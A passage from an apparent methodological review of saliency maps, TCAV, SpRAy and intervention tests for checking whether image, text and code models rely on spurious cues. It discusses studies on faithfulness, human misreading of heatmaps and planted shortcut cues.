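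The researchers then drew maps with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided the average score inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for test images without a watermark and about 2 for those with one, regardless of the network's training data. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a sign of a dog or equally common on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

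A coder who saw the watermark highlighted on many maps would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the network used it to recognise dogs.

However, not all of this is a failure of faithfulness. Clark and colleagues ask whether the maps pick out features that carry information about the class, whereas a faithful map only has to pick out features that affected the output. Networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks must have affected their outputs, and the maps were correct to give them some colour. The researchers also stored the same photographs with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and new networks trained on these files did about as well as before. But with some methods, adding a watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. This is harder to defend, because neither the pictures nor the task had changed. The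 results of these methods seem to depend heavily on how the file stores brightness.

The study used one type of network and default settings. It also discarded the positive and negative signs of the scores, though these might have helped to separate the cases. Every method gave the watermark slightly more weight when it indicated a dog, but a coder would need maps from a second network to notice the difference.

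Jacovi and Goldberg may offer the best defence of this premise. They argue that no explanation is perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model, and that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task. The masking check by Tan and colleagues is evidence that their method is faithful enough for their language models, but it is not evidence about other methods or about images.

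### Whether the display reaches the coder intact

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied how people read coloured words. They showed 150 sentences from online reviews to 50 crowdworkers. The workers thought the colours showed which words had mattered to a model that judges whether a review is positive, but the scores behind the colours were random. For one word per sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. Because the colours were unrelated to the words, a perfect reader would have based the ratings on colour alone.

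The workers did not manage this. Their ratings rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have larger coloured boxes. They gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, which suggests that they mixed in their own view of what matters in a review. One worker gave a brightly coloured full stop only a 3, unsure why a full stop would be important. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Word length and position in the session affected ratings again in a German study with a fact-checking task. Word length still had an effect when the researchers replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real model.

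Coders who work through a hundred heatmaps may all shift their standards in the same way, so that a patch they would have called faint on the fifth map is called strong on the ninetieth. Shuffling the maps separately for each coder would at least keep this drift from favouring one group of maps.

The premise still has a good defence, because colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings in the same study. People mostly read the display correctly, and the distortions were smaller. Better displays can also remove some of them. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with a bar chart above the words, word length no longer affected the ratings, although most of the other distortions remained. Codes that only describe a location can avoid the problem altogether, because a computer can measure them.

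Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) report a less reassuring result in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption at the bottom. The caption always named the object for one network and was always a random word for another. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out whether each relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowdworkers looked at four photographs at a time with their saliency maps, and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network.

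People using the maps chose the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but people thought the caption mattered more than the picture to one network and saw no difference between the two for the other.

This experiment tests the map and the display together. The workers may have misread good maps, or they may have correctly read maps that put too much colour on the captions, which have sharp edges like the watermarks in the cat and dog study. The right answer is also less certain than it looks, because a network that does well without captions might still use them when they are there. The exception is the network with random captions, since those captions could not have helped it.

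### What a highlighted region stands for

Even a faithful map that everyone reads correctly shows only where the important pixels are. Suppose a network recognises spaniels, and its heatmap for a photograph of a brown spaniel is red on the left ear. The coder writes "uses the ear". But the ear is also a drooping shape, a patch of wavy fur, a brown area, and an object in the upper left of the picture. Four networks that each respond to only one of these properties could all mark the ear red.

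More photographs can separate them. The table shows whether the ear would be red on four other dogs:

| Next photograph | Responds to drooping shape | Responds to wavy fur | Responds to brown | Responds to upper left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White spaniel, same pose | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Brown hound with smooth, drooping ears | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Brown spaniel, ear at the lower right | yes | yes | yes | no |
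| Brown dog with wavy fur and upright ears | no | yes | yes | yes |

This is the best defence of the premise, and Glaser's constant comparison suits it. A coder who works that way may notice that the ear stops being red when the dog is white. The rest of the map can also help, because if the network responds to brown, the map should show much of a brown dog's coat in red as well as its ear.

But comparison works only if the properties vary separately in the data. If every spaniel in the collection is brown, has wavy fur and faces left, adding more maps will not help distinguish the four networks. Real networks also combine properties, so the ear might be red on the map only when it is both brown and drooping. The code "ear" doesn't show which properties matter, because it is just the word a person would use for that region. The radiologist has the same problem with "scanner label", which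 could refer to the letters, their brightness, the corner, or the hospital that owns the scanner.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed a method for testing named properties directly, called TCAV. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they cause in one layer of the network. This gives a direction $v$ in that layer that stands for "more striped". For each zebra photograph $x$, the method then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score:

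$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into the zebra score. The result is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. Any set of pictures produces a direction, which may be meaningless, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep only concepts that give consistent results.

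With the spaniels, a user could collect pictures of drooping things, wavy fur and brown surfaces and get a separate result for each property, even though all three occupy the same pixels. The user has to think of the property first, and open coding is a good way to collect candidates. The classifier may also learn something other than the intended concept from the pictures. When the researchers built a direction from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits that executives wear.

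### What it means for a model to use a region

A code such as "relies on the scanner label" describes a role in the model's decision, whereas the map shows only that the output is sensitive to the region. The two can come apart even in a very small model. Suppose a scanner sometimes adds haze to the whole image, equally often for healthy people and for people with tumours. One input, $a$, is the brightness of the lung, which is the tumour's signal $s$ plus the haze $g$. Another input, $b$, is the brightness of an empty corner, which contains only the haze. The best way to find the tumour is to subtract:

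$$f = a - b = (s + g) - g = s$$

With a signal of 3 and a haze of 2, $a$ is 5, $b$ is 2 and the output is 3. The contributions are 5 and $-2$, so the corner is highlighted on a map that shows only the size of the scores. A removal test also shows that the corner matters, because setting it to zero raises the output from 3 to 5. A coder might write "uses the empty corner as a sign of a tumour", which is wrong, since the corner looks the same with and without a tumour. Showing the signs of the scores doesn't fully solve the problem. Haze adds 2 through the lung and subtracts 2 through the corner, so it has no overall effect, but the negative score suggests that it counts against a tumour.

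Statisticians call an input like $b$ a suppressor. Clark and colleagues note that the networks trained with watermarks on half of all the photographs may have used the watermark as a suppressor, to recover what the animal underneath looked like. Those networks did equally well with and without watermarks. An engineer who saw the coloured watermark and tried to correct the network might have made it worse.

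Coders also tend to read a highlighted region as a sign that a feature is present there. Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Black Box*, trained a network to tell from drone photographs how farmers had fertilised their wheat and rye. For a photograph of fertilised plants, they drew one map for the correct answer and one for the wrong answer "unfertilised". Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the plants on the first map and the soil on the second. The plain gradient method highlighted the plants on both. The network might use the leaves for both answers, for example by treating dark green as a sign of fertiliser and yellow as a sign that there was none. A coder who assumes that highlighting shows a feature is present could mistake this for a contradiction.

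Sensitivity also doesn't show how a model gets from its inputs to its output. For example, suppose two programs check whether two numbers, each 0 or 1, are both 1. One adds the numbers and checks whether the total is 2. The other checks the first number and looks at the second only if the first is 1. They always give the same answer, so any method that uses only inputs and outputs gives them identical maps, although they work differently. The programs are a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list among those behind common tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

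People who inspect a model often don't need to know how it computes its output. If a tumour score changes with the hospital's label on the image, the hospital has a reason to investigate. The paper should then say that the score "depends on the label in these cases", not that the model "reasons from the label". Even the weaker claim needs an intervention, such as covering the label and running the model again.

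### Human judgement as a test of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot check the premises by judging whether a map gives a believable account of the model. Experts need an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its decision, so they can only compare the map with how they would have decided, which measures plausibility. For the same reason, researchers should not score a map against regions that experts have marked as correct. An explanation also has to work for wrong predictions, where a faithful map may well highlight something no expert would choose.

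Better decisions by users don't show that a map is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do serious harm if, for example, a judge relies on it to understand why a program predicted that a defendant will reoffend.

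The argument is sound, but it applies to judging explanations, not to every use of inspection. A coder who writes "the colour is on the scanner label" describes a map without judging its quality. That description can lead to a new hypothesis or reveal a gross mismatch, such as a tumour detector whose maps are nearly always brightest outside the body. Neither result proves anything about the model, but researchers can use both to decide what to test next.

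Clark and colleagues discuss a well-known 2019 example in which Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that distinguished horses from cars. A heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark, which suggested that the network might be using it. The researchers then found that the watermark was much more common in one class than in the other, which supported the idea. They needed to check the data because the cat and dog study suggests that the map might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in both classes. Even that check showed only that the network could have used the watermark. Researchers can separately measure how often people notice such cues in practice by using models whose cues they already know.

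### When experts and maps disagree

A mismatch between a map and an expert has at least two possible explanations. The model may work differently from the expert, or the map may misrepresent the model. Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) faced this problem when comparing language models with programmers in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*. An eye tracker recorded where 27 programmers looked while they read and summarised short pieces of Java code. Six models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, summarised 68 of the same pieces. SHAP scored each part of the code by how much its presence changed the model's summary.

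The programmers' gaze and the models' scores had little in common. For any pairing of a model with a measure of gaze, at most 22% of the 68 pieces of code showed a statistically significant correlation. Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, and nearly all the averages were slightly below zero. The models' scores correlated much more strongly with each other, averaging 0.55 to 0.76 where the correlations were significant. Models whose scores were closer to the programmers' gaze did not write better summaries.

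Li and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be a poor measure of what matters to these models, or that the models may read code differently from people, but they do not choose between these explanations. The agreement between the models doesn't show which is right, because SHAP produced all of their scores and may have given them a common pattern. The human data are also hard to interpret, because programmers look longer at code that takes more effort to understand, which need not be the code that determines their summary. For example, the models relied on comments more than the programmers did, but a programmer may read a helpful comment quickly and then spend a minute on a difficult line.

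Nieradzik and colleagues, who also ran the fertiliser study, compared several attribution methods on one network. They had trained it to identify nine kinds of wood under the microscope, which it did about as well as human experts. Wood anatomists marked the important features in 270 images, chosen because the features were easy to see. Every method's maps had a correlation below 0.3 with the experts' marks. This is weak evidence that the network had found its own way of recognising wood, because the methods hardly agreed with each other either. The average correlation between maps of the same image was 0.17, and only Grad-CAM and a closely related method reached about 0.4.

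These maps cannot all be good guides to where the network finds its evidence. If a coder had seen only one method, the code "ignores the features experts use" might have described that method rather than the network. Using a second method is therefore an easy check to make before interpreting a mismatch. Even methods that agree may be misleading, since all five methods in the cat and dog study highlighted the watermark whether or not it was a sign of a dog.

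The researchers also tested which maps correctly showed the pixels the network used. In a deletion test, they blacked out pixels from the highest score down and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. In an insertion test, they started from an image without detail and added the highest-scoring pixels first. Plain gradients did best in the deletion test and Grad-CAM did best in the insertion test. The experts' marks came last in both, which is some evidence that the network uses features other than those the experts marked. But the best method differed between the tests, and a half-blackened image is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may not be a good guide to how it handles ordinary images.

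A mismatch is more informative when a second observation supports the same interpretation. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades eye damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV's results suggested that the model gave a lot of weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious damage. Either the model or TCAV could have been wrong. However, the model also often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1, as one would expect if it gave these aneurysms too much weight.

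## Testing inspection on models whose cues are known

To measure how well inspection works, researchers need models whose cues they already know. They can plant a spurious cue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and see whether people find it in the explanations. The best-known success of inspection, however, the case of the horse photographs, involved a cue that nobody had planted.

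### The tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier. Both had learned to recognise 20 kinds of object from a standard photo collection, and both did well on horses. Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the older classifier they were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

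The researchers then edited the photographs and confirmed that the code "looks at the tag" was right for the older classifier. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened that classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

They had noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes experts a lot of time. To speed this up, they designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person has to inspect only a few. It has four steps:

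1. Draw a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them faster and easier to compare.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a method called spectral clustering.
4. Work out which groups are clearly separate, and show those to a person.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain the third step in more detail. One way to measure the similarity of two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

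$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity between two maps is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they differ more, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The similarities form a matrix $S$, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds its row sums. The method computes $L = I - D^{-1}S$. The number of eigenvalues of $L$ close to zero suggests how many separate groups the maps form.

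Suppose four maps form two pairs, where the maps within each pair are identical and maps from different pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The large gap after the second value indicates two groups. If all four maps were identical, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1, 1 and 1, which indicates one group.

SpRAy sorted the older classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position depends on the picture's format. A cue that moves around more could be scattered over many groups. SpRAy prepares material for open coding but does not replace it, because a person still had to look at each group and name what its heatmaps had in common.

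Grouping maps can help reveal rare strategies. Suppose the tumour program relies on a metal clip in 1% of scans. A random sample of 50 maps has a 61% chance of including none from these scans, and the radiologist would need about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The radiologist might code a single odd map as "no clue". But 10,000 scans would produce about 100 such maps, and SpRAy might group many of them together.

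The horse tag was not rare in this sense, since a random sample of 20 horse pictures would almost certainly include one. SpRAy's more impressive find was that the neural network had learned to use the padding added to aeroplane pictures. The network needed square images, so the software filled in the borders of photographs that were not square, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed the network's use of padding when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object. SpRAy grouped the heatmaps that highlighted the padding separately, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

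These examples show that inspection can find cues nobody suspected, but not how often it misses such cues, because nobody knows what else the two classifiers relied on.

### SpRAy on cues that researchers controlled

Delzer and Bender could count the misses because they had arranged most of the cues themselves. In one test, a network learned to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. Every picture had a watermark, which was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the others. The network got 94% of similar pictures right, but only 51% when bold watermarks were equally common on both kinds of face, so it had learned the watermark and very little about smiles.

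Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to sort the pictures by cue. The sorting was almost perfect when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was the watermark, SpRAy picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six of them did, and it missed four others that did. In a third test, the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender. SpRAy produced no usable groups, perhaps partly because that network relied less on its cue than the watermark network did.

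SpRAy sometimes grouped maps by something other than the planned cue. In a set of tissue images, that cue was a difference in colour between images from two hospitals, but SpRAy separated out a few images with a black bar across them. Delzer and Bender considered this a distraction. Yet the bar appeared in only one of the two classes, so the network may have used it, and someone who wasn't looking for a particular cue might have been glad to find it.

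Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps as points, tried many settings, and drew the group boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have reproduced their results, because they relied on that knowledge to judge which plots looked right.

The tests were deliberately hard. In many of them, each class had at most ten exceptions to the usual pairing of cue and answer, whereas the horse tag appeared in a fifth of the pictures. Sorting every image correctly is also harder than showing a coder one suspicious group. But the results suggest that SpRAy helps with a rare strategy only if enough maps are similar to form a group.

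### Planted cues and human readers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both the explanations and the people who use them. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

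To confirm that a network relied on its cue, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to that class and counted how many switched to it. They considered a network reliant on its cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table shows the average similarity, where 1 means identical:

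| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many copies of an image with random noise added.)

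The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it, and for dogs the difference between the two networks was tiny. With plain gradients, the normal network's maps even looked slightly more like the ideal map. As with the watermarks on cats and dogs, the code "highlights the tag" would not have shown which network relied on it. For hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal map for the blurred background was only 0.13 to 0.21, so coders would probably have missed this cue even in a network that relied on it.

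A similar false alarm can occur with sound. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings used to train a network that recognises emotions. The explanations located the coughs well, but in the example shown, the explanation for a network trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance. This explanation may be faithful, because the unfamiliar noise may have affected the network's output.

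Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed networks. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other. The participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, results from TCAV (the method that tests named concepts such as stripes), the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or predictions alone. These were the median ratings:

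| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network relies on cue, no warning | Network relies on cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no method led people to reject the faulty network without a warning, and that only TCAV did so with one. This holds if rejection means a median rating below 3. But people using TCAV rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one with or without a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made people stricter without helping them tell the networks apart. Heatmap users also rated the faulty network a point lower, with or without a warning. They may have noticed something, although a rating of 3 is unlikely to keep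 a faulty network out of use.

### Why it helps to know the cue

A better reason to think that prior knowledge matters comes from how the methods work. Adebayo and colleagues recommend the following for cues that people can see:

- With heatmaps, choose images that contain the suspected cue, and draw the map for the class that the cue goes with.
- With TCAV, collect examples of the cue and test them against that class.
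- With influential training images, start from a test image that contains the cue, and check whether the training images at the top of the list contain it too.

All three recommendations require someone to name the cue first. If only 2% of scans have a printed label, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, so a radiologist who doesn't suspect the label may see two odd maps and 98 that look normal. A radiologist who already suspects it can instead take 50 scans with the label and 50 without it from the archive.

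The researchers also tested whether images without the cue could reveal the problem. When they used TCAV to test only ordinary medical concepts, such as particular bones of the hand, they detected no difference between a faulty network and a normal one. Heatmaps of hand X-rays without tags did differ between the two networks. For three of the four methods, their similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers class as weak. But someone inspecting a single network has nothing to compare its maps with, and two normal networks might differ just as much if their training started from different random weights.

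### A classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They first object to the similarity scores. In a test with simple shapes, they made some artificial heatmaps that highlighted exactly what each network should rely on and others that were pure noise. On the measure for known cues, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, but in the earlier study, random images had almost no similarity to each other. The scores seem to depend heavily on the kind of image, so a high score alone does not show that a map is useful.

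They then replaced the human reader with a second classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then judged explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on pictures of flat shapes, and 0.99 or more on pictures of three-dimensional ones.

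It did better than chance even on images that contained no cue and belonged to a class unrelated to the cue, scoring 0.59 to 0.69 for the flat shapes and at least 0.98 for the three-dimensional ones. Training on a cue had evidently changed the networks' heatmaps in general, including those for images without the cue.

Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see this information, but they did not test any people. Their classifier also had a large advantage over a radiologist, because it was trained on labelled heatmaps from 140 networks. It was not given the cue's location, but it was trained separately for each cue, so the experiment does not show that it would recognise a kind of cue it was not trained on.

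It is still unclear whether people could learn to do the same. Researchers could give coders heatmaps from networks with and without a known cue, tell them which were which, and then test them on heatmaps from new networks. If the coders improved, lack of practice would partly explain their earlier failures. If they did not, the useful differences may be too subtle for people to see.

### Patterns that depend on the dataset

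The opposite error is to find a pattern that reveals little about the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied this error in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its last layer. A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to sort many sentences by that neuron's number, read the top ten and name what they have in common. This is open coding with groups of sentences instead of heatmaps.

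For neuron 221, the top examples from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top examples from Wikipedia were sentences that began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006". Those from novels included characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A coder who had seen only the Quora questions might have confidently labeled the neuron "song titles".

The full experiment used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Besides single neurons, the researchers tested random directions. They gave each of the 768 numbers a random weight, added up the weighted numbers and sorted the sentences by the total. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the researchers had selected them using the model or at random.

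| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

People found patterns for random directions at least as often as for neurons, so finding a pattern for a neuron does not show that the neuron has a special role. The patterns also varied between the four collections, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Using a single coder is risky because, averaged over both annotators, a person found a pattern in about a third of the sets of random sentences.

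Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The four collections occupy different regions of the space formed by BERT's 768 numbers, so their top sentences do too. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten in any direction are often neighbours with something in common. Finally, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. Annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set, although they did not all judge the same sets.

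Some directions did have a more stable meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's range into five bands and counted common words in each. In 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less common from band to band in all four collections. This suggests looking beyond the top examples, so the radiologist, who has coded only high-scoring scans, should check whether the same codes appear on scans with middling and low scores.

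### A second dataset and dummy items

These results suggest that researchers can check any coding study with little extra work by repeating the coding on a second dataset and mixing in some items that should show no pattern.

The radiologist could apply the same codebook to 100 scans from another hospital. If the scanner-label code disappears because that hospital prints no letters on its scans, the original finding may still be right, but only for the first hospital. It would be more worrying if the colour seemed to follow the edge of the tumour at one hospital and the ribs at the other, because neither description could then be relied on as a general account of the model.

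The radiologist's colleague could make 20 dummy items by laying heatmaps over the wrong scans, then hide them among the 100 real pairs. Suppose the radiologist codes 60% of the real pairs as "lesion". If only 10% of the mismatched pairs get that code, the code depends on how the map fits the scan. If 50% do, perhaps because tumours and heatmap colour both tend to be near the middle, the 60% means very little.

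Shuffling does not work for a cue that is always in the same place. If every scan has its label in the same corner, a map that covers the label on one scan will still cover it when paired with another. A better dummy is a heatmap from another network, either one with random weights, as in the randomisation tests, or one trained on scans without labels. The second is more demanding, because that network's map may also highlight the label.

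Twenty dummies are enough to reveal a high false-alarm rate, but not to rule out a low one. Even if the coder gives none of them the code, the 95% interval for the rate extends to 16%, or to 9% with 40 dummies.

Coders should not see dummy maps while they are still learning what the maps mean. In an experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), some participants studied a classifier using saliency maps that contained no information about it. They then predicted its decisions less accurately than participants who had seen no explanations.

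A list of possible cues can also include some that the model does not use. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), participants judged whether a network used each of five properties of an invented animal. It used only three, so someone who said it used all five would get two wrong.

### A named cue or any cue

The evidence for inspection is better when researchers ask whether a model uses a particular cue, such as a scanner label, than when they ask whether it uses anything it shouldn't. Once someone has named a cue, researchers can choose images that contain it, draw maps for the right class and compare them with maps from a normal network. They still need that comparison because a highlighted cue may be a false alarm, and heatmaps may miss a cue like blur even when people know to look for it.

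They can also check the model's predictions on real data without a map. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that uses cases where the cue points to the wrong answer. For the radiologist, these would be healthy scans with a printed label. If the program reports a tumour on 18 of 60 such scans, but on only 4 of 60 healthy scans without a label, it may well be using the label. The two groups could also differ in other ways, such as coming from different hospitals.

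A positive finding is much more useful than a negative one for answering the broader question. People can discover cues they had not expected, as the horse tag and the aeroplane padding show, and one confirmed cue is enough to answer yes. To answer no, the radiologist would have to know that the coders would have recognised any bad cue and that the sample contained enough scans on which each cue mattered.

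If coders found no bad cues in 100 random maps, the 95% interval for the share of maps that contain one would be 0% to about 4%, even if the coders recognised every bad cue that appeared. A cue such as blur may not stand out in any map, and in that case coding more maps would not help.

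## Following a code with an intervention

A code names something a model may depend on, so it predicts what should happen when that thing changes. If the tumour program treats the scanner label as a sign of a tumour, covering the label should lower its score, and pasting the label onto a healthy scan should raise it. If a program that looks for security flaws "uses variable names", renaming the variables should change its answers. A code such as "highlights something irrelevant" predicts nothing until the coder names the irrelevant thing.

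### Renaming the variables

Programmers can call a variable almost anything without changing what the program does. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, suspected that networks trained to detect security flaws rely on variable names all the same. They tested CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and a similar model, UniXcoder, on two collections of real functions, Devign and Big-Vul. The table shows F1, which balances missed flaws against false alarms:

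| Model and collection | Original names | Random names | Names typical of the opposite class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| CodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder, Big-Vul | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Random renaming made no difference on Devign and little on Big-Vul. A researcher who ran only this test would probably have dropped the code. The researchers then looked up which names were common in the training data. They gave flawed functions names that occurred there only in sound functions, and vice versa. With the five most common names of each kind, F1 fell in every case, by up to 0.20. In one function with a memory leak, CodeBERT's probability of a flaw fell from 0.95 to 0.23 when `s`, `nbits` and `inverse`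 became `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`.

They ran a similar test by inserting library function calls typical of the opposite class behind a condition that is never true, so the calls never run. CodeBERT's F1 on Big-Vul fell from 0.36 to 0.10, but only to 0.35 when the unused code was random.

"Uses variable names" could mean that names help the models find flaws or that names can mislead them. On Devign, the models reached their usual score without the original names, so there is no sign that the names helped. But names could still mislead the models when every name in a function suggested the same wrong answer. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues chose the replacement names knowing the correct answers, so every swap pushed the model towards a mistake. The drop in F1 therefore shows how far names can mislead these models, but not how often they do so in ordinary code.

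### What a null result rules out

F1 combines all the answers into one score, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If renaming turns 8 of 100 answers from right to wrong and another 8 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 16 answers depended on the names. Researchers should therefore count changed answers as well as compare scores.

A model may also have a backup cue. Suppose the tumour score is $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the scanner label, $x_2$ is a sticker from the same hospital, and both equal 1. If the radiologist covers only one of them, the other keeps the score at 1. The score falls only if the radiologist covers both.

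What a null result can show also depends on the number of cases, as it does when a code never appears. With enough cases, it can rule out that this particular edit often changes the output on inputs like those tested, but the model may still use whatever the code names.

A change in the output can mislead as well, because edited inputs, like the half-blackened images of wood, may be unlike the training data. If the radiologist covers the label with a black rectangle, the program may be reacting to the rectangle rather than to the missing label. Placing a rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the scan provides a comparison. The software study used random names and random unused code as its comparison, which showed that renaming or extra code alone was not enough to cause the large drops. Pasting something in carries the same risk, as the watermarks on cats and dogs showed.

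The edit must also change what the code refers to. The masking test by Tan and colleagues did not ensure this, because it hid whichever tokens ranked highest.

### Asking experts what changed

Many codes can't be tested with a simple edit. For example, dermatologists look for an irregular net of pigment in a mole, which nobody can remove with a grey patch. With counterfactual images, the edit comes before the coding. A computer alters the image until the classifier's answer changes, and experts then describe what is different. Unlike a heatmap, the original and altered images together can show whether a region became darker, rounder or more blurred.

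In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method on five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions, two of them smartphone apps. They trained a generator, a network that redraws images, for each program and each of two image collections. From one photograph, the generator made two versions, one that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant.

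Two dermatologists separately reviewed thousands of these images in pairs, blinded and in random order. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and then recorded every difference they noticed. They had no preset list, so this was open coding. The researchers counted how often each attribute differed and whether it was stronger in the malignant or the benign version.

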